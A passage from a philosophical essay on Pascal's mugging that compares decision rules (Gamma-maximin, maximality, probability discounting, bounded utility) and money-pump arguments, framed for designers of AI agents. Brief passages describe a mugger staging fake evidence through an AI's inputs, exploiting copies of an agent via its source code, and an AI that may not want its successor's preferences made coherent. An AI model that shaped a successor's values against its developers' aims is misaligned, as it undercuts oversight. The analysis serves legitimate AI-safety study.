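In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) concedes that permitting an option like C is a fault in maximality. He still finds the rule plausible, because an agent that follows it prefers one option to another only when that option has higher expected value under every function in its set. But this can leave the agent with very few preferences. Mogensen considers a donor who wants only to do the most good and must choose between a charity that protects people from malaria and one that grants wishes to sick children. The long-run effects of either gift are enormous and very hard to foresee, so the malaria charity may have higher expected value under some functions in the donor's set and lower expected value under others. Maximality then permits both gifts. A designer who adopts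 the rule to deal with muggers may get an agent that has no preference in decisions like this one.

### The mugger's promise

Suppose the agent's credence in the mugger's promise ranges from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶. Paying loses the agent 1 day, so its expected value runs from 0 × 10¹⁸ − 1 = −1 day to 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = +99 days. Refusing is worth 0 under every probability function in the set. Under gamma-maximin, the agent compares the lowest expected values, −1 for paying and 0 for refusing, and refuses. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both options, because paying has the higher expected value under some functions and refusing does under others. The table adds a larger promise and a set whose lowest probability is above zero.

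| Range of credences | Days promised | Value of paying, in days | Gamma-maximin | Maximality and E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | −1 to +99 | refuses | permit either |
| 0 to 10⁻¹⁶ | 10²¹ | −1 to +99,999 | refuses | permit either |
| 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | −0.99 to +99 | refuses | permit either |
| 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶ | 10²¹ | +9 to +99,999 | pays | require paying |

A Gamma-maximin agent treats a promise as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would if its credence in the promise were the lower probability. If that probability is 10⁻²⁰, the agent starts paying when the promise exceeds 10²⁰ days. Beyond that point, permissive rules don't protect the agent either, because paying is better under every probability function in the set. Until then, an agent following a permissive rule may either refuse or pay, so the designer has to add a way to choose between the two.

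Philosophers have discussed the lower bound mostly in connection with Pascal's original wager, where the reward is infinite. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Hájek and Jackson, reports Hájek's argument that the wager fails if an agent's range of credences in God's existence may include zero. Neiva shows that the result depends on the decision rule. When the range includes zero, Gamma-maximin compares a religious life with a secular one by their finite payoffs alone. Maximality and E-admissibility permit the religious life, and they also permit the secular one if it is at least as good when there is no God. Neiva leaves open which life has the better finite payoffs. In the test case, refusing does, because paying loses a day if the mugger is lying. Gamma-maximin therefore requires refusal, and maximality and E-admissibility permit it.

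### The mugger's threat

In the threat version of the case, the same range of credences gives refusing an expected value between −100 and 0 days, while paying is worth −1 day under every probability function in the set. Gamma-maximin requires paying, because its worst expected value is −1, compared with −100 for refusing. The permissive rules again allow either choice.

So the agent that was safest against the promise gives in to the threat. With a promise, the worst case for complying is that the mugger is lying, so the agent acts on the lower probability, which protects it, but with a threat, the worst case for refusing is that he is telling the truth, so it acts on the upper probability. It would give up anything less than 100 days to avert the harm, whereas a plain maximiser with a credence in the middle of the range, 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, would give up at most 50. If greater uncertainty raises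 the upper probability to 10⁻¹⁵, the Gamma-maximin agent will give up nearly 1,000 days, even if the lower probability stays at zero.

The designer might drop the assumption that paying averts the harm, and let the set include functions on which the mugger punishes people who pay. Under maximality, the agent may then refuse if even one function makes the harm at least as likely after payment as after refusal. It no longer has to show that the two chances are equal, which was the difficulty for Hiller and Hasan's Pascal. The change helps less under gamma-maximin, because that rule compares the worst case for each option separately. Suppose the chance of harm is at most 10⁻¹⁶ after refusal and at most 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ after payment. The worst case is then −100 days for refusing and −91 for paying, so the agent pays. It would refuse only if the upper probability after payment were at least about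 99% of the upper probability after refusal.

Adding more suspicious functions to the set doesn't help against threats either. A designer could add one with the leverage penalty from the previous section, which gives a credence of 0.5/N to any promise of N days. Under that function every promise is worth half a day, so a Gamma-maximin agent refuses however large N grows, and no function needs to assign the promise zero credence. But an agent with only this function would also refuse the promise, and it would ignore the threat too. If the set also contains a more trusting function, a Gamma-maximin agent uses that one to evaluate the threat. In these two cases, then, the set protects the agent no better than its most suspicious function would alone.

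### What a lower bound of zero costs

A Gamma-maximin agent with a lower probability of zero refuses every promise of this kind, including the honest ones. Evidence can't raise a credence of zero, because Bayes's rule only multiplies the odds. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky, which again multiplies the odds that he is honest by a billion under every function. The highest credence rises from 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻⁷, while the lowest stays at 0. At the highest credence, his promise has an expected value of 100 billion days. The lower expectation of paying is still −1, so the agent refuses, and it would still refuse after any further miracle.

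The same miracle makes the agent more willing to give in to the stranger's threats, because this evidence of extraordinary powers raises the agent's upper probability. The agent would now give up almost 100 billion days to avert the 10¹⁸ bad ones, though it is no more willing to accept the stranger's gifts.

The problem also affects decisions that have nothing to do with muggers. Suppose a new treatment causes a day of discomfort and, if it works, adds 1,000 days of life. The agent's credences that it works initially range from 0 to 0.5. Trials then produce results that are 1,000 times more probable if the treatment works than if it doesn't, so the range becomes 0 to 0.999. The agent still turns the treatment down, because the bottom of the range is still 0. A designer who wanted the range to start at 0 only for muggers' claims would need a way to distinguish them from doctors' claims in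 advance.

Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. In the extreme case, an agent that starts with the full range from 0 to 1 keeps that range after any evidence short of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this did not trouble Walley, who thought that complete ignorance was a trivial state of little practical use as a starting point, but that a slightly narrower range could lead to reasonable conclusions. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also argues that inertia is not an issue for a large class of imprecise credences. Neiva, building on earlier work by Duncan, regards a lower probability of zero for God's existence as a form of dogmatism.

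Rinard (2018) argues in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability* that no rational agent's range includes zero for any contingent claim, meaning one that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false. Excluding zero is enough to make wagering compulsory again when the reward is infinite, but not when it is finite. Suppose the set contains every credence above 0 and up to 10⁻¹⁶. However many days the mugger promises, some of these credences are too small to make the promise worth one day, so an agent using Gamma-maximin still refuses. Evidence doesn't help, because some credences would remain too small even after a miracle multiplied them by a billion. Hájek and Jackson mention that the range could instead start at an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number. But an infinitesimal multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio is still infinitesimal, so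 the agent would still refuse after such evidence.

The agent can learn only if the lowest probability in its range is an ordinary positive number. The table shows how different choices of this number affect a Gamma-maximin agent that would lose 1 day by paying. Evidence is again measured in bits.

| Lower probability | Largest promise it refuses | Evidence needed before it pays for 10¹⁸ days |
|---|---|---|
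| 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ days | 7 bits |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10³⁰ days | 40 bits |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ days | 273 bits |
| 0 | no limit | no amount is enough |

Another option, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is to drop functions from the set if they made the observed evidence extremely improbable. This would do little here. A function with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in the mugger's honesty makes the torn sky only about one part in ten million more probable than a function with a credence of zero does, which is hardly any reason to drop one and keep the other. The difference in probability becomes large only when the evidence favours the mugger by much more than 10¹⁶ to 1.

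### Building a set from the agent's own models

A designer needs a way to produce the set, and one option is to draw it from experts or separately trained models that disagree. This fits Levi's view that a set represents a divided group better than a single compromise function does. But a Gamma-maximin agent's response to a threat then depends entirely on the most credulous member. If nine experts put the probability that the mugger is honest at 10⁻²⁰ and one puts it at 10⁻¹⁰, the agent will give up nearly 100 million days to avert 10¹⁸ bad ones.

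*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a way for an agent to build the set from its own beliefs. The idealised agent starts with a countable list of world models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after any series of actions. It gives each model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes's rule. At each step it builds the set by adding models, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a fixed fraction β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case expected reward across the set is highest, which is Gamma-maximin over a truncated posterior. The agent can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human, and always does so when the worst case for every policy is a reward of zero.

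Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that avoids disasters nobody has described to it. For any event that has never happened and isn't too hard to compute, the agent's list includes a model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. If β is high enough, this disaster model probably stays in the set, so the worst case for causing the event is zero reward. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor. The chance that it ever causes the event on its own initiative is at most (1 − β) / (c × w), where w is the true model's starting weight and c is the disaster model's weight divided by w.

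To apply their method of building the set to the test case, suppose for simplicity that rewards are measured in happy days and that there are only two models, one in which the mugger is honest and one in which he is lying. Let β be 0.95.

| Weight of the honest model | Models kept | Promise of 10¹⁸ days | Threat of 10¹⁸ bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | lying only | refuses | refuses |
| 0.1 | both | refuses | pays |
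| 0.96 | honest only | pays | pays |

In the first row, the agent resists both the threat and the promise, which Gamma-maximin did not manage with a range from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶. It succeeds because the honest model has dropped out of the set, so the rule acts as a probability threshold. With two models, the threshold is exactly 1 − β, or 5%. The jump at the threshold is also very large, because a model's weight determines whether the agent keeps it but has no effect on the worst-case calculation after that. In the second row, refusing the threat counts as 10¹⁸ bad days, as if the mugger were certain to carry it out.

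With more than two models, the threshold depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. A model with a weight above 1 − β is always in the set, but a lighter one may be too. Suppose the agent splits the hypothesis that the mugger is lying into 10¹⁷ models that differ in trivial details, each with a weight of about 10⁻¹⁷. The model in which the mugger is honest, with a weight of 10⁻¹⁶, is now the heaviest, so the agent keeps it and pays to avert the threat. Agents that ignore improbable outcomes have the same weakness.

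Truncation also leaves in place small probabilities inside a model. The agent might have a well-supported model in which one such mugger in 10¹⁶ keeps his word. No value of β removes that chance, and if this is the only model in the set, the promise is worth +99 days and the agent pays. Bounded utility protects Cohen and Hutter's own agent from this mugger. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a 10⁻¹⁶ chance can never add more than 10⁻¹⁶ to the value of a policy.

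The designer also has to set β high enough to keep the agent from causing unprecedented disasters, which can force the agent to take the mugger's threat seriously too. Suppose the true model's weight is 0.01 and the disaster model's is a thousandth of that. To keep the chance of causing the disaster below 1%, 1 − β must be at most 10⁻⁷, and the agent can still leave out a threat with a weight of 10⁻¹⁶. But under a simplicity prior, a disaster model that takes 60 extra bits to describe has a weight about 10¹⁸ times smaller than the true model's. The same guarantee then requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻²², and every threat with a weight of 10⁻¹⁶ is sure to enter the set. A long period under the mentor's control would raise the true model's weight, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, but it wouldn't change the ratio between the two models.

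The mentor may help the agent resist the mugger. An agent that has never met a mugger has never paid or refused one, so both actions are unprecedented. If the set includes a model in which paying leads to disaster and another in which refusing does, and no other actions are available, every policy has a worst case of zero and the agent asks the mentor. When a sensible mentor refuses and nothing terrible happens, this rules out the model in which refusing any mugger leads to disaster. A model in which refusing the next mugger leads to disaster may remain, and then the agent will have to ask again.

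## How each agent can be exploited

An outsider can profit from an agent in two ways. A mugger persuades it to take a bet that looks good by its own standards, whereas a money pump leaves it with less than it could have had, however the world turns out. Resisting one does not protect an agent from the other. A plain maximiser gives the mugger in the test case what he asks for every time, but no finite series of offers will make it give something up for what it could have kept anyway. An agent that ignores small probabilities refuses to give the mugger its day, but a trader who knows its threshold can money-pump it.

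Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book on whether money pumps support the axioms of expected utility, sets a strict standard for them. The agent must know in advance which choices it will face, so a loss doesn't count if it happens only because a trader surprised the agent. The agent must also be rational apart from the preferences being tested.

### A pump for agents that ignore small probabilities

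Kosonen explains that stochastic and tail discounting violate Independence because mixing one gamble with another makes each of its outcomes less probable, so some drop below the threshold while others stay above it. She then applies a money pump that Gustafsson devised for agents that violate Independence.

Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and the agent holds a ticket with a 0.015 chance of winning 100 happy days. The agent knows that if the ticket wins, a trader will offer to swap the 100 days for a 0.5 chance of 1,000 days.

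1. If the ticket wins, the agent will accept the swap, because a 0.5 chance of 1,000 days is worth 500 days to it.
2. The agent foresees this. With the swap, its ticket amounts to a 0.015 × 0.5 = 0.0075 chance of 1,000 days. That is below the threshold, so the ticket is worth nothing.
3. Without the swap, the ticket is a 0.015 chance of 100 days. This is above the threshold, and it is worth 1.5 days under stochastic discounting and about 0.51 under tail discounting.
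4. Before the draw, the trader offers to withdraw the later swap in return for half a day. The agent pays.

The agent now has the ticket it started with and half a day less. If it had turned down both offers, it would have kept both the ticket and the half day, and been better off whether or not the ticket won. In effect, it gave up half a day to remove its own freedom of choice. A plain maximiser would instead give up time to keep that freedom, since it values the ticket at 7.5 days with the swap and 1.5 without.

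Low thresholds make the pump much harder to run, though they also leave the agent open to more muggers. If the threshold is 10⁻⁹, the chance of winning has to be ten million times smaller for the pump to work, so the prizes have to be ten million times larger to earn the trader the same half a day. He would need an agent that already held a ticket for a billion happy days.

### Committing to a plan

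The agent could avoid losing the half day by deciding at the start to refuse the swap, and then refusing it. Philosophers call this resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out the plan it adopted earlier, as long as nothing unexpected has happened, even if it would choose differently if it faced the decision afresh.

Kosonen rejects this defence because the plan can require the agent to take a gamble that anyone would turn down. In her example, the threshold is 0.02 and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. The agent has a 98% chance of receiving $1. In the other 2% of cases it faces a coin flip that either pays $1 or takes $1,000,000, but it can cancel the flip and get nothing. At the start, an agent that uses stochastic discounting prefers the plan to go through with the flip. It values the plan to cancel at 0.98, for the 98% chance of a dollar, and the plan to flip at 0.99, because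 it ignores the 1% chance of losing the million.

An agent that looks ahead and expects to cancel will pay up to a cent to have the option taken away. A resolute agent pays nothing, but it has to flip the coin. A defender of resolute choice can say that actions inside a good plan often look unreasonable in isolation. Kosonen answers that flipping the coin is beyond what even a resolute agent could reasonably do. The agent would stick to its plan however large the loss, even if the flip were almost certain to cause it.

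She adds that the problem doesn't depend on resolute choice or on a trader. If the agent could commit at the start to its later decision, it would commit to the flip. This seems to me much more serious for a designer than the lost cent, because the same agent that dismisses a mugger's threat would commit itself to an even chance of ruin.

The agent can partly avoid this by measuring gains and losses against what it already holds. Compared with going through with the flip, cancelling has a 1% chance of leaving it a million dollars better off and a 1% chance of leaving it a dollar worse off. The agent ignores both chances, so the plans tie, and it breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility and cancels. This works only if the agent holds the gamble from the beginning. If it starts with nothing and a trader offers it the whole arrangement, Kosonen finds that it again picks an option that is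 worse in every state than another available option.

Discounting violates Continuity too, but here the trader can't guarantee himself a profit. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) calls it quasi-exploitation when a scheme gets an agent to give up a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability. An agent that uses stochastic discounting can be quasi-exploited at its threshold. With the threshold at 0.01, it values a 0.01 chance of 10,000 days at 100 days and a 0.00999 chance at nothing. It would give up 50 days to raise the chance from 0.00999 to 0.01, an increase of one in 100,000. This is a terrible trade, but the agent does get a slightly higher chance of the 10,000 days.

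### Two good bets

Agents with credal sets face an argument that needs only two bets. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, imagines an agent whose credence in some claim H ranges from 10% to 80%. It cares only about money, and it knows that it will receive two offers in quick succession:

| | If H is true | If H is false | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
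| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | −$5 | $12.50 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | $5 | $5 |

An agent that is confident enough about H may reasonably take only one of the bets. But refusing both is worse than accepting both whether or not H is true, and the agent can see this beforehand. At least one of the bets has positive expected value under any single probability function, but maximality and E-admissibility allow the agent to refuse A and then refuse B, since each refusal is permissible on its own.

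Elga also lists rules like Gamma-maximin among those that allow an agent to refuse both bets, but a Gamma-maximin agent refuses both only if it doesn't look ahead. If it accepts A, it will then accept B, because the two together guarantee $5 while A alone might be worth −$5. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B and get nothing. An agent that works this out in advance accepts both bets, so the argument applies only to Gamma-maximin agents that don't plan ahead.

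Some defenders of imprecise credences accept the result. Isaac Levi held that an agent need not choose by the same probability function on two separate occasions, and that requiring it to would make its judgements too rigid over time. Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, recalled a general who defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet, and replied that "cowards may be rational". Elga has no further argument against this position. He asks readers to imagine an agent turning down a free $5 and to agree that something has gone wrong.

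He does argue against several repairs, including evaluating every bet at the midpoint of the range, here 45%. The agent then never refuses both bets, but it values a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and evidence too vague to justify an exact credence doesn't justify an exact price either. A plainer objection, for a designer worried about muggers, is that the agent pays the mugger. If its credence in the mugger's promise ranges from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶, the midpoint is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which makes the promise worth 50 days.

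Another repair is for the agent to narrow its range of credences whenever it acts. After it refuses Bet A, its credence in H would range from 60% to 80%, so it would accept Bet B. Elga objects that the agent would be changing its mind without evidence. For example, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, and confident of sunshine by putting on a suede jacket.

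The agent could instead keep its credences unchanged and plan to accept B whenever it refuses A, or it could treat refusing both bets as irrational even though each refusal is permissible on its own. Elga gives the same reply to both proposals. Suppose Sally cares only about money and has either already refused Bet A or never been offered it. Bet B's possible payoffs and her beliefs about H are the same in both cases, so rationality can't require her to accept B in one case and allow her to refuse it in the other.

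This is a good objection if the question is what ideal rationality requires of Sally. It has less force against an engineer, who can give an agent a record of its past choices and a rule against completing a losing sequence. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies the assumption at issue as Decision-Tree Separability, which says that the rational status of an option doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at the choice. Violating this principle may be philosophically unattractive, but an agent that does so still gets the $5.

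### Paying to avoid free information

Looking ahead protects the Gamma-maximin agent from Elga's two bets, but not from a newer money pump by Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. They consider agents that care whether odds are clear or unclear, and they avoid assumptions about how such agents represent their uncertainty.

Let H be the claim that a fair coin lands heads, and let U be a claim with little evidence for or against it, such as that there is life on other planets. For the same prize, the agent would rather bet on H than on U, and would also rather bet against H than against U, as many people do in Ellsberg's urn experiments. Suppose it is about to learn whether H and U match, meaning both are true or both are false.

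1. If they match, a bet on H and a bet on U win in exactly the same circumstances, so the agent is indifferent between them. The same goes for the bets against H and against U.
2. If they don't match, a bet on H wins exactly when a bet against U does, and a bet against H wins exactly when a bet on U does.
3. On learning that they don't match, the agent either finds the bet on U at least as good as the bet on H, or it prefers the bet on H.
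4. If it finds the bet on U at least as good, its original preference for the bet on H has disappeared whichever answer it gets.
5. If it prefers the bet on H, replace each bet with its equivalent from step 2. The agent then prefers the bet against U to the bet against H, so its original preference for the bet against H has disappeared whichever answer it gets.

The agent therefore knows in advance that it will no longer hold one of its preferences after it learns the answer, even though it doesn't know what the answer will be. Elga and Gustafsson assume that its preferences are complete and transitive both before and after it learns the answer. They also assume that once it has learned something, it compares options only by their payoffs in the states that remain possible. This last assumption is hard to reject. If a lottery official announces that the winning number is 5 or 18, a ticket's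 payoff on number 7 no longer matters.

Adding a small penalty to X turns the reversal into a money pump. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y now but knows that it will find Y at least as good as X after either answer. If it holds X with a small penalty, it will strictly prefer Y once it learns the answer, and will swap. A trader offers to let it avoid learning the answer and keep X, in return for a second small penalty. The agent still prefers X with two penalties to Y, so it accepts. It could have learned the answer, declined the swap and kept X with only the first penalty.

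For example, a Gamma-maximin agent might update each probability function in its set by Bayes's rule. Its credence in U ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and it treats U as independent of the coin toss. It holds a bet that pays 100 if the coin lands heads (H), so the bet is worth 50 under every function. After learning whether H and U have the same truth value, it can exchange the bet for a sure 30.

If H and U match, each function's credence in heads becomes its credence in U. If they don't match, it becomes 1 minus its credence in U. Either way, the new credence lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the bet's lower expectation drops from 50 to 20 and the agent will take the sure 30. It would rather pay 10 and have the bet, which is worth 40 after the payment, so it pays 10 to avoid hearing something it could have heard for free.

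Statisticians call this widening "dilation", meaning that the range of credences grows whatever the agent learns. This is odd when the credences are about a fair coin, and the agent's response to it is odder still. An agent with a precise credence of 0.2 in U would exchange the bet if the claims matched and keep it if they didn't, and would value the chance to do so at ½ × 30 + ½ × 80 = 55. An agent with a precise credence of 0.8 would do the opposite and also get 55. No credence in the set puts the value of having the information and the choice below 50. The imprecise agent still pays to avoid them because its rule takes the worst case from one end of the range after one answer and from the other end after the other answer.

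This agent pays because it looks ahead, but an agent that doesn't look ahead loses too. Elga and Gustafsson give a second pump for naive choosers, which pick the best plan without asking whether they will stick to it, and for myopic choosers, which treat every trade as their last. With the same numbers, suppose such an agent starts with a sure 35. A trader offers the coin bet for a fee of 5. The bet is worth 45 after the fee, so the agent accepts. It then learns whether H and U match. Either way, the bet's lower expectation after the fee is now 15, so the agent exchanges it for a sure 30, which is 5 less than it started with.

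Arguments that rely on agents looking ahead often face the objection that an agent working backwards from the last choice may have to trust itself to act rationally at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* explains how to avoid this by designing the offers so that, at every choice, an agent working backwards would pick a move that ends the series. Elga and Gustafsson's pump has this form. Their argument leaves out agents that prefer clear odds only to break exact ties between their options. Such an agent won't accept even a small penalty to avoid unclear odds, so it can't rely on caution to refuse a mugger.

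The pump works without enormous stakes and with any unclear claim. The loss depends on the width of the range. With credences in U between 0.45 and 0.55, the value of the coin bet would fall only from 50 to 45. A designer would leave less to exploit by giving the agent wide ranges only for muggers' claims, rather than for every claim with little evidence behind it.

### Options the agent can't rank

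Elga and Gustafsson's proof doesn't cover maximality or E-admissibility, because agents that use these rules don't have complete preferences. A mugger can exploit this incompleteness. Suppose he promises 10¹⁸ days and the agent's credence in his promise ranges from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶. Both rules permit the agent to give up 1 day for the promise. If it does, the mugger can then offer to return half a day if the agent releases him from the promise. Accepting guarantees a net loss of half a day, which is better than holding the promise under some of the agent's credence functions and worse under others, so both rules permit that too. An agent that makes both trades ends up half a day worse off than if it had refused both.

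This shows only that the agent may lose half a day, since it could also have refused either offer. Gustafsson argues separately for the stronger claim that an agent with incomplete preferences would accept such a loss. His argument adds principles of precaution, under which an agent should avoid a situation if later permissible choices could leave it worse off and none could leave it better off. Critics find these principles unconvincing because an agent that foresees the bad trade can enter the situation and decline the trade.

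Elliott Thornley has argued that money-pump arguments like this one fail for artificial agents, because an agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. In the example, the agent has turned down keeping its whole day. Releasing the mugger would leave it half a day short, which is clearly worse, so it refuses. This policy prevents the money pump, but it requires the agent to remember every option it has refused. It also doesn't determine how to respond to the mugger's promise, so the agent may still pay at the start if it happens to pick that option. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the question is how to model advanced AI, but he doesn't try to settle the matter.

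### Agents that maximise an expectation

Agents with bounded utility or a leverage penalty still maximise expected utility. Suppose such an agent updates by Bayes's rule and faces a finite series of choices. A plan's expected utility at the start is then the average of its expected utilities after each possible piece of news, weighted by the agent's credences. An agent that chooses the best option at every point therefore follows the best overall plan. A plan that is worse than another available plan in every state has a lower expected utility, so the agent never follows it.

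The leverage penalty gives the agent this protection only while it follows Bayes's rule. Yudkowsky preferred an agent that would reconsider its prior if the mugger tore open the sky, and a trader could exploit that revision. Suppose Bayes's rule would give the mugger's claim a credence of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ after this miracle, but the agent will revise it to 1%. Before the miracle, the agent sells the trader a ticket that pays 100 if the claim is true. The price is a tiny fraction of a unit, and the sale is void if no miracle occurs. If the miracle occurs, the agent will buy the ticket back for nearly 1. It therefore loses almost 1 if there is a miracle and gains nothing otherwise.

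An agent with unbounded utility has another weakness, which appears only when the series of offers is infinite. The philosopher Vann McGee described a scheme of this type in 1999. In a simple version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and a trader offers the agent one bet after another on when that will happen:

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
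| 1 | 1 day if heads comes on toss 1 | 3 days if it comes on toss 2 | 1/4 day |
| 2 | 4 days if heads comes on toss 2 | 9 days if it comes on toss 3 | 1/8 day |
| 3 | 10 days if heads comes on toss 3 | 21 days if it comes on toss 4 | 1/16 day |
| 4 | 22 days if heads comes on toss 4 | 45 days if it comes on toss 5 | 1/32 day |

The series continues, with each loss one day larger than the win before it. Every bet has a positive expected value, so a plain maximiser that considers them one at a time accepts them all. But if heads comes on toss 3, it wins 9 days from the second bet and loses 10 from the third. Whichever toss lands heads, it ends up exactly 1 day worse off. Kosonen mentions Jeffrey Russell and Yoav Isaacs's related result that agents with unbounded utilities violate versions of Independence that cover infinitely many prospects at once.

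A sure loss requires infinitely many bets, which no trader can offer. If the trader stops after twenty, the agent has a chance of about one in two million of winning roughly 3.1 million days, and otherwise it almost certainly loses 1 day. This finite version is in effect a small mugging, worth about +0.5 days to the agent in expectation.

The bounded agent from earlier, with its ceiling at a million days, accepts the first eight bets and refuses the ninth, in which it would risk 766 days to win 1,533. Its utility curve has begun to flatten, so 1,533 days have not quite twice the utility of 766. An agent with a leverage penalty also stops accepting bets in practice, because it becomes less confident that the trader can deliver the prizes as they grow. But its utility function is still unbounded, so it would keep accepting if it were certain that he could deliver them.

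### What a mugger can gain by faking evidence

An agent that no trader can money-pump may still give a lot to a persuasive mugger. The mugger can try to raise the agent's credence by staging evidence, which may be easier against an artificial agent if he controls some of its inputs. The table assumes a promise of 10¹⁸ days and again measures evidence in bits. The last column shows the most each agent would give up after 40 bits of evidence, which is about a trillion times more probable if the mugger is honest than if he isn't.

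| Agent | Evidence needed before it gives up 1 day | Most it gives up after 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility, ceiling at 10⁶ days | 34 bits | about 110 days |
| Discounting, threshold at 10⁻⁹ | 24 bits | about 10¹⁴ days |
| Leverage penalty, k = 0.5 | just over 1 bit | about 5 × 10¹¹ days |
| Leverage and complexity penalties, k = 100, 60-bit story | 54 bits | about 8 seconds |
| Gamma-maximin, credences from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶ | no amount is enough | nothing |

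The bounded and discounting agents start with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, and the penalties set the starting credence of the other two. The discounting agent is fairly hard to persuade, but its losses jump once its credence passes the threshold, while the bounded agent's losses grow gradually. The gamma-maximin agent gives in to threats without any evidence. It looks safest in the table only because the table leaves out threats.

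A mugger can also make repeated demands. Suppose a bounded agent has a credence of 1 in 100,000 that the mugger is honest, and he will keep either all of his promises or none. However he divides them up, the agent will give up at most about 10 days in total, because the promises together can't raise its utility above its upper bound. Threats are different because giving in averts only the threat already made, so the mugger can make a new one tomorrow and ask for another 10 days.

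Under the leverage penalty with k at 0.5, the total a mugger can get depends on whether the agent treats his promises as one claim or as separate claims. If it treats them as one, its credence falls as the total promised rises, and he can't get more than half a day without evidence. If it treats them as separate, each new promise can get him another half a day. Adding the complexity penalty restores a limit of k days on the total he can get.

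### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Money pumps are also used to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. Bales sets out the argument, which goes back to Stephen Omohundro and Yudkowsky. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility can be exploited, which makes it less competent. Developers and markets will select for competent systems, so advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility. If this were right, discounting and credal sets would tend to disappear as systems improved, whatever a designer had intended.

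Thornley denies that any theorem shows that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will throw resources away, though people often refer to "coherence theorems" as if one did. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, includes no claim about losses. Showing that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited takes a separate argument for each axiom, and each argument rests on its own assumptions about how the agent plans and what it remembers. Bales points out that for violations of Continuity, nobody has found more than quasi-exploitation.

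Bales also doubts that selection would remove every exploitable preference. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can lead them to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if each member's preferences are consistent, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. Many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because an agent that represents the world in more detail has more preferences to keep consistent.

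He argues that immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it seems. To run a money pump, an outsider has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the relevant goods. Most people who take advantage of others use fraud, threats or better information, which work even on victims whose preferences are perfectly coherent. Making a system immune also takes effort that developers could use to make it better at, say, finance. And a system that helps to train its successor may not want to make its preferences coherent, since the successor would then use resources on outcomes that the original doesn't value.

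Even a correct prediction that AI will maximise expected utility might tell us very little about how it will behave. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to get an apple back. The agent may value a banana at one time, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, in which case it got what it wanted, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. Without some limits on what the agent could value, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

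His own conclusion, which is weaker and more plausible than the original argument, is that pressure for competence will push systems to avoid exploitation mainly in situations they often meet and where someone is likely to take advantage of them. This pressure would probably correct an agent that turned down Elga's free $5 every day, but it would do much less to correct one vulnerable to a money pump that requires a ticket for a billion happy days.

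Bales applies similar reasoning to a Pascalian offer. Suppose someone promises an AI system infinite value in return for £100. The system has to compare paying with other ways of pursuing infinite value, and paying probably isn't the best one, since the stranger may be lying. This is a fair reason to expect the system to refuse. It doesn't make the system's behaviour sensible, because the system may spend the money on another long shot instead, as Russell's donors did when they gave up bed nets for a speculative machine.

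The risk of exploitation in practice depends on who can study the agent. Bales notes that an adversary with access to a system's source code might be able to exploit it in ways that people can't exploit each other. Someone with a copy of a discounting agent could look up its threshold, test offers on the copy until one worked, and then make the same offer to every other copy.

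## Whether each agent keeps to its own plans

An agent can depart from the plan it preferred at the start even when nobody is trying to exploit it. An agent that ignores small probabilities can do this because the risks it ignores one at a time can add up.

### Many small risks

Suppose the agent ignores probabilities below 10⁻⁶ and has a million tasks to do. In each task it can take a shortcut that gains it 1 happy day but has a 9 × 10⁻⁷ chance of causing a disaster that costs 10 million days. A plain maximiser declines because the expected loss of 9 days exceeds the gain of 1 day. The discounting agent ignores the risk and takes the shortcut every time. The chance of at least one disaster over the million tasks is 1 − (1 − 9 × 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.59.

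The agent could apply its threshold to whole plans instead of single acts. It would then reject the plan of taking every shortcut, and even a plan with two, because their combined risk of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ is above the threshold and makes the plan worth 2 − 18 = −16 days. But a plan with exactly one shortcut has a risk below the threshold, so the agent prefers that plan and takes the shortcut straight away. If nothing goes wrong and it plans again for the remaining tasks, the best plan again contains exactly one shortcut. An agent that replans after every task therefore takes all million shortcuts, the plan it rejected at the start.

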